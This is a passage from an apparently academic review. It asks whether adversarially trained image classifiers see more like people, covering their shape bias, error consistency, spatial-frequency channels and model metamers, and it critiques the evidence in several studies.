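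The paper's summary simplifies its results. The paper reports that robust networks did better than standard ones on all three kinds of texture-free picture, but the robust GoogLeNet did slightly worse on paintings and hardly better on black-and-white pictures. Only the robust ResNet-50 did much better on both black-and-white pictures and silhouettes. The paper also reports that robust networks did no better on the ImageNet-C corruptions, but the robust AlexNet scored almost ten points higher than the standard one.

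Chen and colleagues tested each pair of networks on photographs that both had classified correctly, so both started from 100% accuracy. This selection favours the standard network. For ResNet-50, the test set contains about 94% of the photographs that the robust network gets right but only 72% of those that the standard one gets right. The excluded photographs are probably harder, so the standard network is tested mostly on easy cases, while the robust network is also tested on ones it only just recognised. Almost any alteration should therefore hurt the robust network more. This makes the robust network's gains on texture-free pictures more convincing and its losses on shuffled pictures less convincing.

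Geirhos and colleagues included the silhouettes and line drawings from the original texture study in their 2021 benchmark, and Gavrikov and colleagues reported separate scores for each. The standard ResNet-50 recognised 77 of the 160 silhouettes, and the robust one (ℓ2, budget 3) recognised 97. These scores are far higher than those in the table because the networks chose among 16 categories instead of 1,000 classes. On line drawings of the same objects, the number rose only from 38 to 41 of 160. On sketches, accuracy fell from 61% to 59%. People recognised 87% of the line drawings and 92% of the sketches.

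Line drawings and sketches show outlines at least as clearly as silhouettes do, so better recognition of outlines should have helped with all three. A simpler explanation that fits these numbers better is that adversarial training makes a network rely less on surface detail. This helps when that detail is missing or misleading, but does little to help the network recognise an object from lines alone. The explanation also fits the result of Doshi and colleagues, whose robust networks did not improve at telling apart two animals made of the same pieces. A robust network may lose more from shuffling because it relies on larger patterns that patch borders cut through, even if it is no better at judging how the parts of an object are arranged.

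### Do robust networks make human errors?

Preferring the same cue as people is a weaker requirement than making the same mistakes. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured the latter by error consistency. For each image, it records whether two observers are both right or both wrong, and compares the share of such agreements, c_obs, with the share expected if their errors were unrelated, c_exp:

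c_exp = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two observers' accuracies. A κ of 0 means they agree at chance level, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

Suppose a person classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and a network 80. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, with both expected to fail on two images. If the network fails on seven of the ten images that the person gets wrong, they agree on 84 images, and κ is (0.84 − 0.74) / 0.26, or about 0.38. If it failed on all ten, κ would still be only 0.62, because the network makes ten other errors. Error consistency also ignores which wrong answers were given, so a person who mistakes a cat for a dog and a network that calls the cat a truck count as agreeing.

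On the conflict images, where the shape category counts as correct, κ averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a standard ResNet-50 and a person. Standard networks agreed with one another far more than with people. Even CORnet-S, which was modelled on the primate visual system, made much the same errors as ResNet-50 (κ = 0.711).

The 2021 study extended the measure to 17 sets of altered images. Ninety people gave a total of 85,120 answers, and each image appeared for 200 milliseconds. The next table shows the results for ResNet-50s with different ℓ2 budgets. "Distance from people" is the average squared difference between a network's accuracy and a person's under the same conditions, so lower values are more human-like.

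| Network | Accuracy on altered images | Distance from people | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ε = 0 | 54.5% | 0.086 | 0.178 |
| ResNet-50, ε = 0.5 | 55.1% | 0.078 | 0.203 |
| ResNet-50, ε = 1 | 54.7% | 0.079 | 0.224 |
| ResNet-50, ε = 3 | 53.0% | 0.079 | 0.239 |
| ResNet-50, ε = 5 | 50.1% | 0.087 | 0.240 |
| A different standard ResNet-50 | 55.9% | 0.087 | 0.208 |
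| BiT-M ResNet-50, 14 million training images | 65.4% | 0.042 | 0.240 |
| CLIP, 400 million training images | 70.8% | 0.023 | 0.281 |

Error consistency rises with the budget, but nearly all of the rise comes by ε = 3, while accuracy keeps falling after that. Gavrikov and colleagues report figures close to these, 17.9% at ε = 0 and 23.9% at ε = 3, as expected, since the networks and images are the same. They also found gains of similar size in two other ResNets and, with ℓ∞ training, in the smallest XCiT.

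The conflict images cannot account for all of the 0.06 rise in average κ. They are only one of 17 equally weighted sets, so κ on that set would have to rise by about 1 to produce the whole increase, which is more than the scale allows. Higher accuracy does not explain it either, since average accuracy fell slightly. Robust networks do seem to fail on somewhat more of the images that people find hard.

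The size of the gain, however, depends on the baseline. The standard ResNet-50 from the PyTorch library had an error consistency of 0.208, higher than the network with ε = 0.5. Against that baseline, the gain at ε = 3 is half as large. The network with ε = 0 is the better comparison because it came from the same collection as the robust ones, but both baselines are standard ResNet-50s and their scores differ by 0.03, so error consistency can vary by that much without adversarial training.

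Training on more data worked at least as well as adversarial training. BiT-M, an ordinary convolutional network trained on 14 million images, matched the highest score of the robust networks and also became much more accurate on altered images. CLIP did better still. Geirhos and colleagues found that on sketches, adversarially trained networks made errors more like those of other networks than those of people, whereas the errors of CLIP and a few other networks trained on very large collections came close to the human pattern. Averaged over all 17 sets, a substantial gap remained between even those networks and people.

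### What adversarial training makes worse

Adversarial training hardly changes ResNet-50's average accuracy on altered images because large gains and losses cancel out. This table shows some of them, using figures from Gavrikov and colleagues. The robust ResNet-50 was trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, and the robust XCiT with an ℓ∞ budget of 4 on the pixel scale of 0 to 255. High-pass images keep only fine detail, and eidolon images shift details locally, as if seen through uneven glass.

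| Altered images | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, robust | XCiT, standard | XCiT, robust | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower contrast | 83.6% | 32.1% | 98.9% | 47.6% | 66.1% |
| Rotated | 73.9% | 63.8% | 81.4% | 70.7% | 84.5% |
| Uniform noise | 38.0% | 26.1% | 55.6% | 40.5% | 55.4% |
| High-pass | 33.7% | 26.2% | 69.8% | 37.0% | 46.4% |
| Eidolon I | 49.1% | 66.1% | 55.1% | 66.5% | 60.8% |
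| Redrawn as paintings | 34.4% | 41.8% | 57.8% | 48.8% | 47.1% |

Adversarial training hurts recognition most when contrast is reduced. The standard ResNet-50 recognised faded pictures better than people did, while the robust one recognised only about half as many as people. Adversarial training is meant to make networks insensitive to small changes, and fading a picture changes most of its pixels by far more than the budget allows. The kind of fading also seems to matter. Zhang and Zhu set p to 0.25 in their saturation formula, a setting that turns middling values grey but leaves pure black and white unchanged, and found that robust and standard networks lost about the same amount of accuracy on Caltech-256.

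Robust networks also struggle with rotated and noisy images. Geirhos and colleagues reported that turning images by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%, and concluded that gaining robustness to small perturbations seems to reduce robustness to large ones. Adversarial training lowers overall accuracy more in transformers than in ResNets. The smallest XCiT's average over all 17 sets fell from 68.9% to 60.6%, and unlike the ResNets it got worse at recognising photographs redrawn as paintings.

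However, a network that loses accuracy can end up closer to human performance. On high-pass images, the standard XCiT was 23 points more accurate than people, while the robust one was 9 points less accurate. On low-contrast images, ResNet-50 moved further from people, going from 18 points above them to 34 points below. Gavrikov and colleagues attribute several of these changes to the levels of detail that robust networks use.

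### How much is due to lower accuracy?

A network that is less accurate on ordinary photographs will probably do worse on altered ones too. Gavrikov and colleagues' figures allow a rough check, because their standard ResNet-18 and their robust WideResNet-50-2 (a larger ResNet, trained with the ℓ∞ norm) are almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, at 69.8% and 68.4%.

ResNet-18 classified 20% of the cue-conflict images by shape, while the robust network classified 45% by shape. Error consistency with people was 0.186 for ResNet-18 and 0.240 for the robust network. Chen and colleagues found a similar difference between a standard AlexNet and a robust ResNet-50, which had shape biases of 26% and 70% despite similar ImageNet accuracy (56.5% and 57.9%). Low accuracy is therefore a poor explanation for the shift toward shape.

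Lower overall accuracy explains some of the robust network's losses better than others. On rotated images, a standard WideResNet-50-2 scored 75%, the robust version 65% and a standard ResNet-18 68%, so about 70% of the robust network's loss also appears in a less accurate standard network. The same calculation gives roughly half for noise and slightly more for high-pass images. For low contrast it gives only about a fifth, because ResNet-18 still recognised 72% of those images and the robust network 33%. These shares are approximate, since ResNet-18 is also smaller than the other two networks, but the weakness at low contrast is the loss most clearly specific to adversarial training.

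## Which spatial frequencies networks and people use

Adversarial training may shift networks toward shape by teaching them to ignore fine detail. Researchers test this idea by separating images into spatial frequencies, which describe how rapidly brightness changes across a picture. In a photograph of a zebra, brightness changes slowly from the pale grass to the animal's body, faster from stripe to stripe, and faster still from hair to hair. Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies, and the Fourier transform calculates the strength of each. Frequency is usually measured in cycles per image. Four dark bars alternating with four light ones make four cycles, and an image 224 pixels wide can hold at most 112 cycles from side to side.

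Low frequencies carry an object's rough outline, and high frequencies carry fine detail such as fur and grain. A sharp outline also contains high frequencies, but it remains visible when blurring removes them.

### Why small perturbations might target fine detail

Most of the energy in natural images is at low frequencies, so fine detail consists of small differences between pixels. A perturbation too weak to hide an outline can still overwrite this detail. A network that relies on fine detail is therefore easy to attack, and adversarial training should teach it to rely on coarser patterns, including outlines.

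Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, made part of this argument precise. They split each image into a low-frequency and a high-frequency part, x = x_low + x_high. Suppose a network classifies x correctly but assigns x_low to a different class. If the perturbation budget ε is larger than the size of x_high, an attacker can subtract x_high, so the network cannot be both accurate and robust on that image. They assume that people see only x_low, since otherwise removing x_high might change what the picture shows.

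Wang and colleagues found such images in CIFAR-10. They show eight that a ResNet-18 classified correctly from the original or from the high-frequency part alone, but wrongly from the low-frequency part, which looks almost the same as the original to a person. These are selected examples, and another experiment suggests that high frequencies are less useful in general. Using the same split, they trained networks on only one part of each image and tested them on ordinary images. Accuracy was 75.2% after training on the low-frequency parts and 10.0%, or chance, after training on the high-frequency parts. The second network was trained without low frequencies, and their presence in the test images may have disrupted its predictions, so the result does not show that high frequencies contain no useful information.

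Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, showed that networks can learn to classify images from high spatial frequencies alone. ImageNet networks trained and tested on images with only high frequencies reached 50% accuracy, although the remaining patterns were nearly invisible to people. However, networks trained on ordinary photographs can hardly classify images from these patterns alone. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, found that a standard ResNet-50 kept only about 1% of its usual accuracy on high-frequency images.

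Yin and colleagues added wave patterns of fixed ℓ2 norm to CIFAR-10 images, one at a time, to find out which frequencies disturb a network. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained one was much more robust at high frequencies but somewhat less robust at the lowest. Ordinary corruptions showed a similar trade-off. Adversarial training raised accuracy from 68% to 83% under shot noise, which is mostly fine-grained, but lowered it from 90% to 73% under fog, which mainly changes low frequencies.

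Adversarial perturbations also use lower frequencies. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations against the standard network were spread fairly evenly across frequencies. These perturbations contain more fine detail than natural images do, but filtering it out would not make the network safe, because an attacker could use lower frequencies instead. Perturbations against the adversarially trained network were concentrated at low frequencies, as natural images are.

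Two disturbances with the same frequency content can also affect a network very differently. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency, but its accuracy in the densest real fog was 46%, compared with 74% for the standard network.

### From low frequencies to shape

Gavrikov and colleagues used frequency to explain both the shift toward shape and the losses on altered images. Texture depends on high frequencies, while an object's overall shape depends on low ones. Cue-conflict images contain both, so a network that has become less sensitive to high frequencies should classify them by shape more often. They suggest that the losses arise because small perturbations barely change an image's overall mix of frequencies, so adversarial training does not train a network on images with an unusual mix, such as low-contrast ones.

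They acknowledge that this account does not explain why adversarial training helped convolutional networks classify photographs redrawn as paintings but made transformers worse at it. Line drawings are also difficult to explain, because their mix of frequencies is very different from that of photographs, yet ResNet-18's accuracy on them rose from 18% to 28% after adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 3.

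Adversarial training seems to make networks benefit less from high frequencies without making them better at using low ones. Gavrikov and Keuper removed high frequencies from ImageNet photographs at four cutoffs. On average, a standard ResNet-50 kept 63% of its usual accuracy and an adversarially trained one (ℓ2, budget 3) kept 76%. But the adversarially trained network was less accurate on the unfiltered photographs (62.8% against 76.2%), so both networks classified about 48% of the filtered ones correctly.

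A preference for shape does not require greater reliance on low frequencies either. Across the 48 ResNet-50s that Gavrikov and Keuper tested, shape bias was correlated (0.66) with the share of accuracy a network kept when high frequencies were removed. But the ResNet-50 trained on stylized images, which has a strong shape bias, kept only 56% of its accuracy, less than the standard network.

### Inside robust networks

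If adversarial training makes networks ignore fine detail, their filters (grids of weights) should become smoother. Chen and colleagues measured smoothness by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring weights. After adversarial training, the average across convolutional layers fell from 110.2 to 63.6 in AlexNet and from 36.5 to 22.8 in GoogLeNet, but rose slightly in ResNet-50, from 18.4 to 20.0. The first-layer filters looked smoother in all three adversarially trained networks, so the ResNet-50 average may not reflect a change in that layer. But ResNet-50 had the largest rise in shape bias of the three, so that rise did not require smoother filters throughout the network.

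Chen and colleagues also tested whether the smoother filters in the robust AlexNet block noise. They added random noise to photographs and measured the total variation, or roughness, of each first-layer channel, which is the map of one filter's responses across the image. Noise made the standard network's channels rougher but barely changed the robust network's.

Network Dissection identifies what a channel detects by comparing the regions where it responds with regions that people have labelled with about 1,400 concepts, such as "dog", "striped" or "red". The channel gets the label that overlaps best. By this measure, the robust GoogLeNet had 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors than the standard one, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer detectors of object parts. The remaining object detectors also tended to detect simpler objects. For example, the robust AlexNet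 had 30 fewer channels for dogs and 40 more for sky than the standard AlexNet.

A network with more texture detectors can still prefer shape, because an outline is made of simple local patterns. Network Dissection has no label for a single line or a silhouette, so it can classify an edge detector as a texture detector. A channel labelled "striped" may respond to any strong edge, and later layers can combine edges at different positions into the outline of a cat. The network trained on stylized images likewise had more texture and colour detectors and fewer object detectors than a standard ResNet-50, despite its strong shape bias.

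Chen and colleagues tested this by switching off one channel at a time and counting how many answers on cue-conflict images changed. Switching off texture channels changed some shape answers in both the standard and the robust AlexNet, so these channels also help with shape. In the standard network, it changed nearly twice as many texture answers as shape answers, while in the robust network it changed about the same number of each. Chen and colleagues concluded that the robust network's channels are general-purpose detectors, not strongly specialized for either cue.

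The counts depend on how many answers of each kind a network gives, so they do not establish that conclusion. The standard AlexNet gives almost three times as many texture answers as shape answers, while the robust one gives nearly twice as many shape answers as texture answers. Switching off a texture channel in the robust network changes a larger share of its texture answers than of its shape answers. The texture channels therefore contribute to shape decisions but seem to matter more for texture.

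### Masking one band at a time

Unlike these experiments, *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) compares the frequencies that networks use with those that people use. It uses critical-band masking, a method from hearing research that adds noise to one range of frequencies at a time. If the noise prevents recognition, the observer was relying on that range.

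The experiment used photographs from the same 16 categories as the cue-conflict test, converted to grey and reduced to 20% contrast so that noise could be added without pushing pixels beyond black or white. The noise came in four strengths and seven frequency bands, each one octave wide. An octave is a doubling of frequency, so 28 to 56 cycles per image is one octave and 28 to 112 is two. Fourteen people and 76 networks classified the images, and the people had no time limit.

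For each band, Subramanian and colleagues found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%. They turned these thresholds into sensitivity scores from 0 to 4, with higher scores for bands where weaker noise was enough, and fitted a bell curve to the scores:

sensitivity(x) = A × e^(−(x − μ)² / (2σ²))

width in octaves = 2σ × √(ln 4)

Here x is the number of octaves above 1.75 cycles per image, μ is the centre of the curve, A its height and σ its spread. The range of frequencies under the curve is called the channel. For people, the channel was 1.0 octave wide (σ = 0.42) and centred at about 40 cycles per image, which matches the narrow channel earlier studies found for letter recognition. For a standard ResNet-50, the channel was 4.0 octaves wide (σ = 1.69), with nearly the same centre. Noise therefore disrupts the network in many frequency bands where it hardly affects people.

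The paper reports that the networks' channels are 2.3 to 6.0 octaves wide, which it describes as two to four times, or more, the width of the human channel. The ratio depends on how the human width is calculated. The 1.0-octave figure comes from a curve fitted to the average of all 14 people. Curves fitted to each person separately had an average width of 1.43 octaves, which is a fairer comparison because the networks were also fitted one at a time. Using that width, the narrowest network channel is about 1.6 times as wide as the human one.

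Networks with narrower channels tended to have a stronger shape bias. Width alone accounted for 29% of the differences in shape bias between networks, and adding centre and peak sensitivity raised this to 51%. People fit this pattern, with the narrowest channel and the strongest shape bias.

### Adversarial training widens the channel

In ResNet-50s that differed only in their ℓ2 perturbation budget, Subramanian and colleagues reported that the channel became wider as robustness increased, moving further from the human width. This is the opposite of what adversarial training should do if narrower channels go with a stronger shape bias.

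The evidence in the original paper is weaker than its summary suggests. The fitted curves imply that the width does not increase steadily with the budget. It is about 4.5 octaves for a budget of 0, 3.9 for budgets of 0.03 and 0.05, 4.9 for 0.1 and 6.4 for 0.25. According to the main text, the network with a budget of 1 has the greatest width, but the supplement lists the networks with budgets of 1, 3 and 5 as impossible to test, because they classified fewer than half of the low-contrast images correctly even without noise. The method may also exaggerate the width for networks whose accuracy without noise is just above 50%. If a network starts at 52%, a little noise in any band can push it below 50%, and every band then appears important.

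The link between the channel and robustness is also uncertain. Among the adversarially trained networks, the three channel properties together accounted for 66% of the differences in accuracy under attack. But three unrelated random measurements would, on average, account for a third of the differences among ten networks and half among seven. Channel width correlated significantly with robustness under a very strong attack, which could change each pixel value by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation was not significant under a more usual attack with a limit of 4/255, about 0.016. Subramanian and colleagues think the weaker attack did not separate the networks enough.

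Gavrikov and Keuper repeated the test on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using all 1,000 classes. To correct for the contrast problem, they divided each network's accuracy by its accuracy on low-contrast images without noise. The table shows some of their results for ResNet-50.

| Training | Shape bias | Channel width (octaves) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21% | 5.7 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 0.1 | 28% | 6.5 |
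| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 1 | 48% | 7.9 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 3 | 65% | 7.5 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 62% | 10.5 |
| Heavily altered images (DeepAugment and AugMix) | 52% | 4.7 |
| Newer PyTorch training recipe | 17% | 3.9 |

Adversarial training still widens the channel after the correction. In the paper's measurements, adversarially trained networks have some of the widest channels, although one passage lists them among the narrowest. The largest widths are imprecise because the seven bands cover only about seven octaves. A width of 7.5 or 10.5 octaves means that noise harms the network to a similar degree in almost every band. The correction may also be incomplete, because all the images still have low contrast. Robust networks respond weakly to low-contrast images, so noise of any frequency may disrupt them more easily.

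The results also weaken the link between a narrow channel and shape bias. Training on heavily altered images gave a shape bias of 52% with a channel narrower than the standard one, while adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 1 gave 48% with a much wider channel. The newer recipe produced the narrowest channel in the table and the lowest shape bias. Some of the original correlation may therefore come from other differences among the 76 networks, such as their architecture.

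These findings seem to conflict with the greater resistance to high-frequency noise that Yin and colleagues observed, but their adversarially trained network classified CIFAR-10 images, which can hold at most 16 cycles across. Such small images cannot contain the frequencies of the human channel that Subramanian and colleagues found, at 28 to 56 cycles per image. Yin and colleagues also left the contrast unchanged. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on the dataset, as well as on the architecture and training method.

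A robust network can thus benefit less from fine detail and still be disrupted by noise in that range. Removing a frequency band and adding noise to it are different tests, and Subramanian and colleagues note that they give different results in people too. In the masking test, people relied on a middle band and were hardly affected by noise at the lowest frequencies, whereas the simple account assumes that people rely on low frequencies.

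### Steering networks toward the human band

Subramanian and colleagues suggested that narrowing a network's channel might make it more robust. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested a related idea by training networks to rely on particular frequencies. They began with networks whose internal activations had been trained to resemble human brain activity, which makes them more robust without adversarial training. They estimated which frequencies each network relied on from the frequencies in successful attacks against it. Networks that relied more on the human band were more robust (rank correlation 0.98), as were those that relied more on frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image (0.87).

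They then trained new networks on a mix of ordinary photographs and altered ones, which kept one band intact and had the positions of the wave patterns in the others scrambled. Keeping the human band intact made networks rely on it more, as intended, but also made them less robust, and using more altered photographs reduced robustness further. Keeping low frequencies intact improved robustness modestly at most, even though it shifted the networks' reliance much further than training on brain activity had. Combining photographs that kept the human band with others that kept the lowest frequencies also reduced robustness.

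Shao and colleagues concluded that the change in frequencies is probably a by-product of learning more brain-like features. Steering the networks toward either band brought their internal activations little or no closer to human brain activity. None of these networks was adversarially trained, and the experiment did not measure shape bias, so it does not directly test why adversarial training shifts networks toward shape. It does show that a network can use the same frequencies as people without extracting the same information from them.

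Limiting images to a range of frequencies matched to human vision may still help networks give more human-like answers. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) found that this brought networks' behaviour closer to that of people.

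## Images that a network cannot tell apart: the metamer test

Using a network to make images can show what information it extracts from an image, which spatial frequencies alone do not reveal. Images made with robust networks often look like real objects, and this is much of the basis for the claim that these networks have human-like features. The metamer test checks this claim more strictly. Researchers make images that a network processes almost exactly as it processes a photograph, then ask people what the images show.

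### Images made with robust networks

The loss gradients that Tsipras and colleagues plotted looked like noise for standard networks and followed visible edges for robust ones, like Zhang and Zhu's saliency maps. Tsipras's team only rescaled and clipped the values for display, without averaging over noisy copies of the image.

They then changed the images far more than the training attacks could. Their robust network for Restricted ImageNet had trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1, and they now allowed a change of 40, which is about 26 levels per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale if spread evenly. Raising the loss in this way produced a noisy version of the original image with a standard network, but with a robust network the result often looked like an object of another class.

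Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used this effect to generate images. They drew a random starting image from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of one class, then adjusted its pixels to raise a robust network's score for that class. On ImageNet, the results had an Inception Score of 259.0, against 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. The Inception Score is high when another classifier labels the pictures confidently and the labels vary. But Santurkar and colleagues point out that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which can also raise other classifiers' confidence. Their pictures did worse than BigGAN's on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated pictures with real ones, scoring 36.0 against 7.4 (lower is better).

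A network can also produce convincing pictures without being a good classifier. The network that made these ImageNet pictures was only 45% accurate. When the researchers used robust networks to turn pictures of horses into pictures of zebras, they found that networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks could rely on the background instead of the animal.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used the activation-matching method that Ilyas and colleagues used to build their robust dataset. They adjusted one photograph to match the activations of a second. With a robust network, the resulting image resembled the second photograph, even when that photograph showed a kind of object absent from the training data. A small change to the pixels was enough for a close match in the standard network, but the robust network required a change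 much larger than those allowed during its adversarial training.

### Why the gradients look meaningful

Tsipras and colleagues point out that robust networks, like people, ignore small changes to pixels. This explains why the gradients contain less noise, but not why the remaining pattern looks like an object.

Classifiers made robust without adversarial training can also have such gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found them with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its scores over many copies of an image, each with different random noise. Their main experiments used a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images but not on adversarial ones. Changing an image to raise the network's score for a class added recognisable features of that class, as it does with an adversarially trained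 network. With strong noise, the procedure tended to produce a single object, and with weaker noise it scattered features across the picture. The images often lacked overall coherence; a generated "solar dish", for example, contained several overlapping dishes.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, attribute the effect to robustness off the image manifold. Most possible arrangements of pixels look like static. The realistic images form a thin, curved surface in the space of all images, and this surface is the manifold. A small step along it turns one plausible photograph into another, for example by tilting a dog's head slightly. A step off it adds something that real photographs do not contain, such as an unnatural grain. A network is robust off the manifold if steps of the second kind have little effect on its output compared with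 steps in general:

off-manifold share = E[ (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² ] / E[ (f(x + u) − f(x))² ]

Here f is the network's score for a class, u is small random noise, and u_off is the part of the noise that points off the manifold. Suppose there are only two directions, and the score changes by 3 per unit along the manifold and by 1 per unit off it. If the noise is equally strong in both directions, the share is 1² / (3² + 1²) = 0.1. The gradient is (3, 1), so its off-manifold component also accounts for a tenth of its squared length. Srinivas and colleagues proved that the two fractions agree whenever the noise is very small. A network that is robust to off-manifold noise therefore has gradients that lie mostly along the manifold, and following them changes an image in realistic ways.

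Robust training penalizes sensitivity in every direction, so it is unclear why it would favour directions along the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a network needs some of its sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart, but can lose the rest without becoming less accurate. They have not proved this for deep networks. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, moderate robust training made ResNet-18s less sensitive off the manifold while barely changing their sensitivity along it. Stronger robust training reduced both, and accuracy fell steeply. The gradients looked most like images at an intermediate strength. The researchers assessed this by comparing the gradients with those of an image generator, using a similarity measure based on AlexNet, and did not have people judge them.

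Even if this account is right, a meaningful gradient does not have to highlight core features. Srinivas and colleagues expect an ideal classifier's gradients to highlight whatever carries information about the label, which they note can include the background.

The link also works in the other direction. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks directly to have gradients that look meaningful, and these networks became more robust. Robustness and meaningful-looking gradients therefore seem closely connected.

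### How to make a metamer

A gradient shows which changes to an image would alter a network's answer, but not all the changes that would leave it the same, some of which may make the image unrecognisable to a person. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for such changes and tested the resulting images on people.

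The term "metamer" comes from research on colour vision. A mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light, because both produce the same responses in the eye's three types of colour receptor. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a natural image at a chosen stage of a network. Feather and colleagues made one by recording the activations A that a photograph produced at that stage. They then took an image of random grey noise and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent, keeping the network's weights fixed, to minimize

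‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A′ stands for the activations of the new image. The procedure took 24,000 steps and placed no limit on how far the image could end up from the photograph. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's much better than those of random pairs of training images matched each other, and if the network assigned both images to the same category.

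Matching one stage also matches every later stage, because each stage receives only the output of the one before. If a stage adds two numbers, for example, the pairs 2 and 6 and 3 and 5 both give 8, and nothing later in the network can recover the difference. Earlier stages may still respond quite differently to the two images. (Some networks have connections that skip layers, so Feather and colleagues used only stages where all the branches had come together again.)

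Metamers reveal a network's invariances, which are the differences between images that it discards. If a network discards only what people also discard when they recognise objects, people must be able to recognise all of its metamers. A metamer that looks like static therefore shows that the network has discarded something people need. Passing the test doesn't show that a network discards the same information as people, because a network that copied its input would also pass. Its only metamer would be the photograph itself.

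Feather and colleagues asked people to name the category rather than judge whether a metamer and a photograph looked the same. People can notice differences in grain or colour that are irrelevant to an object's category, so a same-or-different task would be an unfair test of networks trained only to classify.

### What people recognised

The experiments used 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of the 16 categories in the cue-conflict test. The 270 participants each took part online in one of 12 experiments and saw every photograph in only one version, either the original or a metamer from one stage of one network. As in the cue-conflict test, they saw each image briefly (here for 300 milliseconds) and then chose among 16 icons, so chance accuracy was 6.25%. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people had recognised 89% of the natural images, and the online participants did at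 least as well.

For ten standard networks, including five trained on datasets larger than ImageNet, people's recognition of the metamers fell from stage to stage and ended near chance. Many of the late-stage metamers looked like noise. People's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern, so the images did not seem to consistently resemble another category. Each network recognised its own metamers about as well as the photographs.

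Feather and colleagues also tested SimCLR and three similar networks, which learn without labels. Some had more recognisable metamers at intermediate stages, but recognition again approached chance at the final stage. Training ResNet-50 or AlexNet on stylized images did not help either. A network can therefore acquire a strong shape bias and still respond the same way to a photograph and to an image that looks like noise.

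Adversarial training might not have helped, because it teaches a network to ignore changes that people ignore, whereas the metamer test checks whether the network also ignores changes that people notice. For example, a classifier that used only a picture's average colour would be hard to fool with small perturbations, but a plain square of that colour would be a metamer of the picture.

Still, all five adversarially trained image networks in the main comparison had more recognisable metamers than their standard counterparts. Random perturbations of the same size gave no such benefit, so training on slightly altered pictures is not enough. This does not contradict the results of Kaur and colleagues, who used much stronger noise. In their main experiments, the noise was typically about 65 times as large as a random perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 3, the limit used to train one of the robust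 ResNet-50s. They also averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies of each image.

Metamers from robust networks might also be easier to recognise simply because they are smoother. To check this, Feather and colleagues made metamers from a standard AlexNet with an added penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. People recognised these metamers more often than those made without the penalty, but less often than those from an adversarially trained AlexNet. The penalty also changes what the test measures, because it adds information about natural images that the network itself may lack.

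People still recognised late-stage metamers from adversarially trained networks less often than natural images. The multiple-choice task probably understates the remaining gap, since a vague impression of wings or wheels is enough to rule out most of the 16 categories. Late-stage metamers from two networks trained to recognise spoken words also sounded like noise to people, and adversarial training generally made them easier to understand without removing the gap.

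### Is robustness the cause?

Across 26 image networks, robustness to attack correlated at 0.73 with how well people recognised metamers from the final stage. Most of this correlation came from the difference between the standard networks, which had low robustness and poorly recognisable metamers, and the adversarially trained ones, which did better on both. The same correlation would appear if adversarial training made metamers more recognisable through some effect other than robustness.

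Feather and colleagues tested 25 adversarially trained networks from the RobustBench collection. The networks varied considerably in robustness and in how well people could recognize their metamers, but the correlation between the two was only 0.31 and not statistically significant (P = 0.099). The researchers concluded that something about adversarial training other than robustness itself improves the metamers.

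The result is too imprecise to support the second half of that conclusion. With 25 networks, an observed correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly −0.1 to 0.6. The relationship may also be nonlinear. Srinivas and colleagues found that gradients become less image-like when robust training is too strong. If metamers behave the same way, a loss at high levels of robust training could partly hide a benefit at moderate levels. The 25 networks do show that a robustness score is a poor predictor of how recognisable a network's metamers will be.

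Two modified AlexNets provide more direct evidence. LowpassAlexNet blurs its activations slightly before reducing their resolution, which prevents fine patterns from turning into false coarse ones. VOneAlexNet begins with fixed filters modelled on the first visual area of the primate brain and adds noise to their responses during training. Both resisted attacks about equally well, and better than an ordinary AlexNet, but people recognised the metamers of LowpassAlexNet much more often than those of VOneAlexNet. Two equally robust networks can thus have very different invariances. However, the advantage appeared mainly at intermediate stages, with little improvement at the final stage, where the correlations were measured.

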